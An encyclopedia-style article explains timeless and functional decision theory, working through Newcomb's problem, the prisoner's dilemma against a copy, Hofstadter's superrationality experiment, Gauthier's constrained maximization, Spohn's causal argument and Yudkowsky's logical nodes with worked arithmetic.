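# Timeless and functional decision theory

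## Predictors, copies and the two older decision theories

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are related theories of rational choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, proposed TDT in 2009 and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under both theories, a decision is the output of a procedure, and an agent should choose as if setting that output everywhere the procedure runs or someone forecasts its output. This changes nothing in most of life, but it matters when the world contains copies of the agent, or people who act on a good forecast of what the agent will do.

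Philosophers already had two theories that cover such cases. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act that would be the best news, judged by conditioning their beliefs on having done it. The two groups nearly always make the same choice, but they choose differently in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. TDT grew out of dissatisfaction with both theories.

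### Expected utility, seeing and doing

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has two possible acts (carry it or leave it) and faces two possible states of the world (rain or no rain). Each combination of an act and a state is an outcome, and its utility is a number for how much the person would like it. Suppose a dry walk with free hands has a utility of 10, a soaking has 0, and a walk with an umbrella has 8 in any weather. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, against 8 for carrying it, so the person leaves it at home.

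The person looks out the window and sees a wet sidewalk. Yudkowsky took this example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to explain causal graphs. In a causal graph each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The graph here has only two arrows, one from rain to the wet sidewalk and one from the sprinkler to the wet sidewalk. Suppose it rains on 10% of mornings, the sprinkler runs on 20% regardless of the weather, and either one always wets the sidewalk. Then the sidewalk is dry on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of mornings and wet on 28%. In general, the conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B, and it is undefined if B has probability zero. The probability of rain given a wet sidewalk, P(rain | wet), is therefore 0.10 / 0.28, or about 36%. At that chance of rain, going without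 the umbrella is worth only about 6.4, so the person takes it.

Suppose instead that the person wet the sidewalk with a bucket of water. Pearl represents this as an intervention on the graph, written do(wet), which cuts the arrows leading into the node, sets the node's value directly, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The sidewalk becomes more slippery because slipperiness is an effect of wetness, but the chance of rain stays at 10% because rain is upstream. So P(rain | wet) is 36%, while P(rain | do(wet)) is 10%, and wetting the sidewalk gives the person no new reason to take an umbrella.

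English expresses the same difference through verb forms. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the standard pair of examples. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot must accept that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did. Only someone who believes in a conspiracy accepts that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have.

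EDT and CDT have the averaging in common. They differ over which kind of probability goes into it. Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and U(*o*) for its utility, and let Σ mean "add up over all the possible outcomes":

- EDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)
- CDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

An evidential theorist treats their own act as evidence, like a wet sidewalk seen from the window. A causal theorist treats it as an intervention, like emptying a bucket onto the sidewalk. An evidential theorist still would not empty buckets in the hope of rain, because they would know they had emptied the bucket, and that is no evidence about the weather. The two formulas give different answers only where the act is evidence of something it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT, CDT and FDT all yield the same choice when everything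 that correlates with the act is an effect of it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem on which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Accounts differ on the predictor's accuracy. Nozick's predictor is almost certainly right, and the one in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper has never been wrong in a thousand games. Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%, which simplifies the arithmetic.

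A player faces two boxes. Box A is open and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, right 99% of the time in the past, has already made a forecast of the choice. She put the million in box B if she forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if she forecast two-boxing. Then she went away, and nothing can now alter what is in the box. The player knows all of this. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility, the possible outcomes are these:

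| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (B is full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential theorist conditions on the act, and so considers box B 99% likely to be full if the player takes one box and 99% likely to be empty if the player takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
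- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So followers of EDT take one box, which has a far higher expected payoff. They would do so even if the predictor were right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. However, a player who is certain of two-boxing cannot condition on one-boxing, because that would mean dividing by a probability of zero. The evidential case for one box therefore assumes that the player gives both acts some chance.

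In a causal theorist's graph, the player's disposition, which the predictor studied, has one arrow to the forecast and another to the act. The forecast has an arrow to the contents of box B, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. Setting the act by hand removes the arrow from the disposition to the act. The contents of box B do not change, because they are not downstream of the act. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

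The philosophers who founded CDT reached this result before Pearl developed his graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker suggested the method in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He proposed replacing the probability of a forecast given the act with the probability that the forecast would have been made *if the player were to act that way*. Because the forecast has already been made, that probability is the same for both acts. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished two quantities that earlier writers had conflated, an act's value as news and its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants.

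Since *p* drops out of the comparison, two-boxers can argue without probabilities. One act dominates another if it is never worse in any state of the world and is better in at least one. In the table, taking both boxes dominates because it is better by $1,000 in each column. Yudkowsky asks his reader to imagine that box B has no back, so that a friend can look inside but cannot signal to the player. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, she can tell that the player would leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A two-boxer will add that the player does not need to know what she sees.

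Dominance arguments can go badly wrong. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, and concludes that it is better not to study. This ignores that studying raises the chance of passing. Dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about what kind of independence is needed. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the difference between the two theories to this question. An evidential theorist requires *probabilistic* independence, which the contents of box B lack because they match the act 99% of the time, so the dominance argument does not apply. A causal theorist requires only *causal* independence, which the contents have, so dominance recommends taking both boxes. Nozick had already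 suggested limiting the principle to states that the act does not causally influence, and he favored taking both boxes, though without complete confidence.

One-boxers point out that they end up with the money. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. If she paid a million dollars to anybody who believed that the sky is green, the payment wouldn't make the belief rational. Some defenders of CDT concede that a sensible person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition does cause the predictor to fill it. They still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. This position is consistent, but it implies that a rational person would prepare to do something irrational. In a passage that Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reprints, Nozick recalls putting the problem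 to a large number of friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they divided about evenly over what it was.

The evidential reasoning that supports one-boxing gives a bad result in another case, where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. An agent who heeds every correlation takes one box but also gives up smoking for no benefit, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An agent who ignores any correlation that the act does not cause will smoke, but will also take two boxes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently both one-box and smoke. In both cases, something the act cannot affect settles whether the agent gets the large prize, and the agent then chooses whether to take a small, certain one. Nozick had more cautiously asked one-boxers to explain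 how such cases differ. Defenders of TDT and FDT answer that a predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not, so they hold that a single rule can lead an agent both to take one box and to smoke.

### The theories and their authors

Arbital's introduction groups the newer proposals under the name "logical decision theories". What they have in common is the principle that an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its own decision algorithm, wherever that output turns up. Their authors disagree about how to work out what would follow from a different output, and about what an agent should do with the things it has already observed. The main works are these:

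- 2009: Yudkowsky describes TDT in posts on LessWrong, a web forum that he founded. He adds nodes for the outputs of computations to Pearl's causal graphs, and has the agent choose the output of its own.
- 2009: Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, posts the idea behind updateless decision theory (UDT) on the same forum. An agent that follows UDT judges its possible responses from its prior beliefs, without first conditioning on what it has observed.
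- 2010: The Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, publishes Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, a manuscript of more than a hundred pages.
- 2017: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *Functional Decision Theory*, with one formula for each of EDT, CDT and FDT. They name Dai's posts and Yudkowsky's manuscript among the forerunners, along with older work by philosophers such as David Gauthier.
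- 2020: The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares present FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. It grew out of material that was left over from early drafts of the 2017 paper, according to MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of that work.

MIRI, a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, works on the safety of advanced AI. Predictors and copies are a more practical concern for programs than for people. Anyone who has a program's code can run it on a given input to see what it will do, so predicting it very well doesn't require a superhuman mind. They can also copy the program, and two copies of a deterministic program will produce the same output from the same input. People face weaker versions of the same situation. Arbital's introduction counts deciding whether to turn down a lowball offer as a Newcomblike problem, since the person making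 the offer may have guessed beforehand what the other side would accept.

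## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the traditional story the players are suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares open their 2017 paper with a version in which the second player is the first one's perfect psychological twin. The two reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know it, but neither can influence the other. The payoffs are these:

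| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets $0, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent's own payoffs are the four amounts from Newcomb's problem, in the same places.

### Lewis's case for defecting

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner may take or leave a transparent box that holds $1,000. If a prisoner leaves it, the *other* prisoner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Taking the $1,000 counts as defecting, and the outcomes are those in the table.

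A prisoner can take a thousand dollars. She may also receive a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that her million depends on whether her partner leaves his thousand, rather than on whether someone predicted that she would leave hers.

Lewis closed that gap in small steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process takes place whose result could support one. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the player in a replica of her situation to see what the replica does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The other prisoner, who faces the same choice, can also serve as a replica, though usually a poor one.

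Causal and evidential theorists can disagree even when the replica is a poor one. An evidential theorist will leave the thousand if the replica's reliability, which Lewis averaged over her two possible acts, is above 50.05%, the same condition as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are not confined to science fiction, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". But Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ significantly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

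Lewis held that defecting is rational no matter how alike the players are or how sure they are that they will decide alike. He relied on the same dominance argument that supports taking two boxes. Two causal theorists who reason this way get $1,000 each. When causal theorists lose money in Newcomb's problem, they can blame a predictor who rewards irrationality. That reply sounds odder here, because there is no predictor, and each player does badly only because the other is as rational as she is.

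### One function, two players

A follower of FDT starts from a different description of the choice. She regards her reasoning as one run of a decision function, and her twin's reasoning as another run of the same function on the same inputs. She then argues as follows:

1. The function will return either "cooperate" or "defect".
2. If it returns "cooperate", she cooperates. So does her twin, whose act is the output of the same function. She gets $1,000,000.
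3. If it returns "defect", both defect, and she gets $1,000.
4. She prefers $1,000,000, so the function returns "cooperate".

Functional decision theory excludes the outcomes worth $1,001,000 and $0 because no output of the function leads to them. A causal theorist includes them because she holds the twin's act fixed while varying her own.

The agent does not need to care about her twin to cooperate. Against a player who was going to cooperate no matter what, she would defect and take the extra thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that cooperating does not distinguish FDT from EDT. An evidential theorist also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too.

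Whether the reasoning is sound depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. A second paper by Lewis, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, describes one-boxers as people convinced by indicative conditionals, such as "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did". On his view, "if I defect, my twin defects" can be true while "if I were to defect, my twin would defect" is false, since the twin would have acted the same way regardless. Others think the second conditional is also true. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with two matching halves, where a person who throws a stone can be certain that a double in the other half throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the double's act, thought it as good as real causation for getting things done, and complained that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points.

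*One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, December 2026), a LessWrong post, reduces the dispute to whether one copy would have defected if the other had. Its example is two identical robots loyal to rival gangs, so kindness can't explain their cooperation. If both cooperate, the writer would tell either robot that it did the right thing, because the other would have defected if it had. A robot that reasoned like Lewis would deny that the other would have defected. The two sides can agree on everything that happens in either room, so inspecting the robots won't settle the dispute. The writer sides with cooperation partly because the robot that reasons like Lewis loses money, which causal theorists accept.

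### When the other player may not be a copy

Outside thought experiments, a player is rarely sure of facing a copy. Suppose the other player runs the agent's own function with probability *r*. Otherwise the other player chooses independently and cooperates with probability *q*. For a follower of FDT, the two acts are worth:

- Cooperate: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000
- Defect: *r* × $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × [*q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000]

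The square bracket simplifies to *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the value of defecting is $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × *q* × $1,000,000. Subtracting this from the value of cooperating removes every term that contains *q*:

- Cooperate − defect = *r* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Cooperating is better when *r*, the probability that the other player is a copy, exceeds 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The agent does not need to estimate how strangers behave, because a stranger's choice is worth the same to her whichever act she picks. A copy always matches her choice, and an independent player matches it half the time on average over her two acts. The average reliability is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, which equals Lewis's figure of 50.05% when *r* is 0.1%.

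The threshold is this low only because a million is so much more than a thousand. If the payoffs are instead $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, $5 for a lone defector, and nothing for a lone cooperator, cooperating is better only if *r* exceeds (1 + *q*) / (3 + *q*). That is a third if independent players always defect and a half if they always cooperate. The calculation treats the other player as either a copy or a stranger, so it doesn't settle how to count someone who reasons in nearly the same way.

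### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Those smaller payoffs come from an experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who reported it in *Scientific American* in June 1983 and reprinted the column in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C or D, to serve as their move against each of the other nineteen. The magazine would pay them real money. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95. He told them to win as much money as they could for themselves, consult nobody, and phone in their answers the same day.

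Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so defectors earned $43 and cooperators $15. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate. Most of the defectors he quoted gave the dominance argument. The physicist Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the choice, reasoned that he could not affect what anybody else did. Some cooperators acted for reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning but still defected. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and worked out his best reply to a group with six or seven cooperators.

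Hofstadter argued for cooperating by comparing reasoning to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If reason alone settles what to do in the game, then all rational players will choose the same letter, and each of them prefers $57 to $19. He thought the argument held even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes on the player's desk. Someone who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 changes only her belief about what the envelopes contain. He called thinkers "superrational" if they include in their calculations the fact that everyone in the group is such a thinker.

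The experiment shows how Hofstadter's friends reasoned, but it is weak evidence about how they should have reasoned. A follower of FDT in the same game would have asked how many of the others were reasoning as she was. If *k* of the nineteen were and the rest were sure to defect, she would earn 3 × *k* dollars by cooperating and $19 by defecting, so cooperating would be better only if *k* were at least seven. By Hofstadter's account, nearly everyone had missed the crucial step, so her best choice in that group was to defect. Superrationality gives no such answer for mixed groups, because Hofstadter defined it for groups in which everybody has it. Demski and co-authors note in an online encyclopedia entry that he never published a full theory and explained the idea through examples.

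The Platonia dilemma is the most instructive of these examples. Twenty leading thinkers each receive a letter offering a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram within 48 hours, provided that only one of them does. Nobody wins if they all reason alike and send telegrams, or if they all hold back. Hofstadter's solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen face comes up. The chance that exactly one of them sends a telegram is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, so each player has just under a 2% chance of winning. Players who share a function can thus still act differently if the function returns a probability and each of them has their own die. The hard part is abiding by the roll, since 19 of the 20 faces require a player to give up on a billion dollars. Hofstadter replied that people who would ignore the die never really decided to abide by it.

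Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a case in which cooperating is riskier. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Pushing it pays $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain, and Wolf would push. Refraining has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. That chance is about 38% if each of them has an independent 5% chance of pushing, but it falls below 10% if each has a 12% chance. Hofstadter worried that clever players would notice their own slight hesitation, infer that the others were hesitating too, and decide to push.

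### Drescher's acausal self-interest

The computer scientist Gary Drescher came closer to FDT in *Good and Real* (2006), which defends cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners. If defecting is the right choice for one player, it is also right for the other. One player's cooperation cannot cause the other's, but it can entail it, and Drescher accepted this as a way of pursuing one's own ends. He called the motive "acausal self-interest" and linked it to Kant's ethics.

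In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at an AI conference, Drescher (2009) argued that a machine can make real choices in a deterministic universe, without free will that escapes the laws of physics. His argument addresses the objection that two identical machines have nothing to choose if their outputs follow from how they are built. FDT requires a similar view, since its followers deliberate about the output of a function that has only one output for a given input. Drescher considered what an act entails, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask what follows from the function's output, of which the agent's act is only one result.

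### Choosing a disposition in advance

Other philosophers defended cooperation by considering what kind of person it is most beneficial to be. The best known is David Gauthier, whose book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) recommends becoming a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with people disposed to cooperate in return and defects against everybody else. A "straightforward maximizer" always takes the act with the best payoff at the time. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarizes the argument in two steps. Acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain. Once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

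The first step requires that people can partly read each other. Gauthier's word for this was "translucent". Take the dollar payoffs of the copy dilemma and a population that is half constrained and half straightforward. Suppose two constrained maximizers recognize each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect, and suppose a straightforward one fools a constrained one 20% of the time. The averages are then:

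- Constrained: half of (0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $1,000) plus half of (0.8 × $1,000), or $400,500
- Straightforward: half of (0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000) plus half of $1,000, or $101,000

Constrained maximizers' advantage depends on their ability to recognize straightforward maximizers. If they were as likely to trust a straightforward maximizer as another constrained one, the straightforward maximizers would do slightly better.

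The second step drew more criticism. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) described someone who protects his freedom by becoming disposed to ignore threats, since would-be extortionists can see this disposition and won't bother to threaten him. Then, in a momentary lapse, an extortionist threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Ignoring the threat now means death. Gauthier had once accepted that ignoring it would still be rational. He later retreated to the claim that acting on a disposition is rational if the person has reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better.

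*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) presents the revised view, starting with an example of two farmers. The first farmer's crops are ripe next week and the second's a week later. The second will help only if he expects help in return. The first is about to retire to Florida, so returning the help would only burden him, and he is a poor liar. If he judges every act by its effects from that moment on, he knows he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely say that he will. Each then harvests alone, and both are worse off than if they had helped each other. Gauthier concluded that a person should evaluate whole ways of deliberating by their effects, including the opportunities they create. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even if another act would be better for the person at the time.

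Gauthier's farmer gets help because his neighbor can see that he is sincere, so his disposition *causes* the help. Twins in separate rooms cannot see each other, so this mechanism cannot explain why they should cooperate. For the same reason, a causal theorist will agree with FDT about some copies and not about others. Suppose someone will copy her on Tuesday and she will play against the copy on Wednesday. On Monday she would commit herself to cooperating, because the copy would inherit the commitment and she would then collect $1,000,000. If she is first offered the commitment on Wednesday morning, she will refuse it, because it can no longer affect the copy. A follower of FDT cooperates in both cases without needing a commitment.

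Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory with the example of Eve, to whom Satan offers an apple in infinitely many slices, each half the size of the last. Each slice is worth having whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but God expels her from Eden for accepting infinitely many slices, a loss of 10 units. They blamed her inability to bind herself rather than the theory. The philosopher Christopher Meacham rejected this excuse in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), and also showed that it cannot save a causal decision theorist from Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made her forecast before the player was born, no commitment the player can make will affect it, so the player will take both boxes and get $1,000.

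Meacham's central notion is a comprehensive strategy, a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. An agent can evaluate whole strategies from her initial beliefs and then carry out the best one, which brings Meacham close to UDT. But this does not by itself settle the copy dilemma, because an agent who evaluates strategies by their causal effects will still find that hers has no effect on her twin.

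### Spohn's causal argument for one box

Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher who had defended two-boxing since 1976, tried to get the million without leaving CDT. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argued that the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem omits the decision itself. He distinguished the *act* of taking one or two boxes, B, from the *decision* that causes it, B*. By a decision he meant the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. P is the prediction, M the money, and X some unknown factor that shapes both the player and the forecast. He compared four graphs:

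| Graph | Arrows | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | B → M, P → M | Two boxes |
| Standard, plus an arrow from act to prediction | B → M, P → M, B → P | One box |
| With the decision, and an outside common cause | X → B*, X → P, B* → B, B → M, P → M | Two boxes |
| With the decision as the common cause | B* → B, B* → P, B → M, P → M | One box |

Taken literally, the arrow from the act B to the prediction P would mean that the act changes the past, which Spohn thought absurd. But acts and predictions match so well that, if neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells had called this cause X and left it unknown. A player who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about X from her act, so Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn proposed that the common cause is the decision itself, B*. A player whose decision influences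 the prediction should decide on one box, for ordinary causal reasons, and then carry out that decision. Removing B* to simplify the graph produces the arrow from B to P, which Spohn described as a shadow of the common cause.

He also tested the proposal on smoking. He agreed with other causal theorists that a person may as well smoke when the desire to smoke and the cancer merely share a cause. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thought a rational person would avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. He thought only the second case had the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

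The difficulty is that B* can cause the prediction only if it comes earlier, yet most players first think about the boxes when standing in front of them. Spohn answered that a rational player was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before they consider the question. He admitted that this may be the weak part of his account.

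An earlier paper by Spohn extends the approach to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Copies who have never met are a hard case for it. They decide separately, and neither decision causes the other. Their only causal connection is whatever made them alike. This puts them in the position of Eells's player with her unknown X, and a causal theorist in that position defects. Yudkowsky and Soares identify the common element as the mathematical function that both players compute. A function has no date, so there is no question of whether it came before the prediction.

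## Two calculators and the graphs of timeless decision theory

In his 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky represented the function that copies share as a separate node in a causal graph. His argument for the node begins with an example that involves no choice. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and the other on Neptune, will each multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment and display the result. No signal can pass between them in time to affect what either displays. An observer has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, and is satisfied that they hold the right numbers and multiply correctly. She hasn't worked out the product, but someone reliable has told her that it is either 669186 or 669168.

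She gives each number a 50% chance of appearing in Mongolia and a 50% chance of appearing on Neptune. She is also sure that the displays will match. These beliefs are sensible, but an ordinary causal graph cannot represent them.

### Why an ordinary graph fails

In a causal graph, two variables correlate only if one influences the other or they have a common cause. If they only share causes, an observer who knows those causes completely learns nothing more about one variable by observing the other. The causes are then said to "screen off" one variable from the other.

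Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with dice. Someone rolls a die, writes down the number and sends sealed copies to Mongolia and Neptune. A helper in each place rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. The two totals correlate. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the envelope holds at least a 4, so the total on Neptune is at least 5. A graph needs a node for the number in the envelope, with an arrow to each total. Anyone who opens an envelope knows this common cause and can learn nothing more about one total from the other.

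The calculators also have a common cause, the factory that made them. Arrows run from the factory to the state of each calculator, and from each state to that calculator's display. But the observer has already inspected both states, which is like opening the envelope. The graph therefore makes the displays independent, and gives every pair of numbers a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%:

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Ordinary graph | Observer's belief |
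|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Anyone who bet by the ordinary graph would lose money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. Yudkowsky remarks that a sensible person would not pay ten cents for it, but it is worth $25 according to the ordinary graph. Another ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168. Exactly one of these will happen, so the buyer is certain to make ten cents. But the ticket has only a 75% chance of paying according to the ordinary graph, so someone using the graph would value it at about $1.58 and turn down a certain profit.

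Perhaps the graph merely leaves out some physical resemblance between the machines. Alex Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows that adding one does not help. Altair imagines Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers who have never had any contact, and who build machines that multiply the same two numbers. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the states of the machines, *o*₁ and *o*₂ their outputs, and *c* any physical factor that made the machines alike. The probability of the states and outputs together is

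P(*o*₁ | *s*₁) × P(*o*₂ | *s*₂) × Σ P(*s*₁ | *c*) × P(*s*₂ | *c*) × P(*c*),

where the sum runs over the values of *c*. That sum is just P(*s*₁, *s*₂). Dividing by it gives the probability of the outputs for someone who knows both states, which is P(*o*₁ | *s*₁) × P(*o*₂ | *s*₂). The factor *c* has dropped out, and the outputs are independent again. Nor can the graph treat the two outputs as a single variable, since one machine might turn out to have a fault when it carries digits.

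Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number, so speaking of its probability makes no sense. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll in a sealed envelope is fixed too. He also offers the objector a choice between two gambles. In one, the objector dies if the product is 669186. In the other, he dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, a 15 in 16 chance of dying. Somebody who prefers the first gamble is acting on a degree of belief about the product, and further gambles of this kind would show that this degree of belief is close to 50%.

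### The logical node

Yudkowsky's repair is to add a node for the result of 678 × 987 itself, with an arrow to each display. This is a logical node, and its probabilities express the observer's uncertainty about the output of a computation. The probability of any pair of displays is now a sum over the two possible products, 669186 and 669168:

- Both show 669186: 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 50%
- Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168: 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0%

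An observer can't see a logical node directly, so she learns its value from something physical that she believes tracks it, such as a display, a pencil calculation or her own mental arithmetic. If she sees the display of the calculator in Mongolia, she infers the product, and from that what the calculator on Neptune displays, although nothing has traveled between the two calculators.

Evidence passes through the node in the usual way even when the calculators are unreliable. In a 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considered three calculators that have computed 123 × 456, two showing 56,088 and the third showing 56,086. Suppose these are the only possible answers, both are equally likely at first, and each calculator independently errs one time in a hundred. Given the three displays, the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of 56,088.

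The node must stand for a *computation* rather than an *algorithm*. An algorithm, in Yudkowsky's usage, is a template such as "multiply by X", whose output varies with its input. Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives a fully specified computation, which has the same output wherever it is run. A node for multiplication in general would have no single value to determine what the calculators display. Likewise, a logical node for an agent stands for the output of her decision function on particular inputs, and two people with the same function but different information may act differently.

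Yudkowsky labels the node the "Platonic output", but he claims only that uncertainty about computations behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, with the same pattern of correlations and screening off. He says he does not mean that numbers exist in a realm of their own and act on calculators. A graph with a node for a calculator also makes good predictions, although fundamental physics has no object that corresponds to one. An observer who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would already know the product and would not need the node.

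### Andy and Bob

Andy is an uploaded person whose mind runs exactly on a computer, so experimenters can copy him and repeat his thinking step by step. At 7:00 they copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it a recording that says they have already either filled box B or left it empty, and watch what it chooses. If it takes only box B, they put $1,000,000 in Andy's box B. At 8:00 Andy hears the same recording, which in his case is true, and makes his own choice. In this version of Newcomb's problem, running the copy explains why the predictor is right.

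The graph has the following arrows:

- from Andy's state at 7:00 to the simulated Andy's choice, and to Andy's choice at 8:00
- from the logical node, which stands for the output of Andy's decision computation, to the same two choices
- from the simulated Andy's choice to the contents of box B
- from the contents of box B, and from Andy's choice at 8:00, to the payoff

An onlooker who has inspected Andy at 7:00 but can't work out what he will do is in the same position as the observer of the calculators, and she still expects the two choices to match. Because complete knowledge of Andy's state at 7:00 does not remove the correlation, he is a counterexample to Eells's argument for taking both boxes.

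Bob is a causal theorist who has watched the predictor get a thousand games right. When he sees the next player take only box B, he predicts that it contains a million dollars. On his own turn, he evaluates taking only box B by cutting the arrows into his own act and holding the contents of the box fixed. He reasons that the predictor knows he is a causal theorist and has left the box empty, so he would get nothing if he took only box B.

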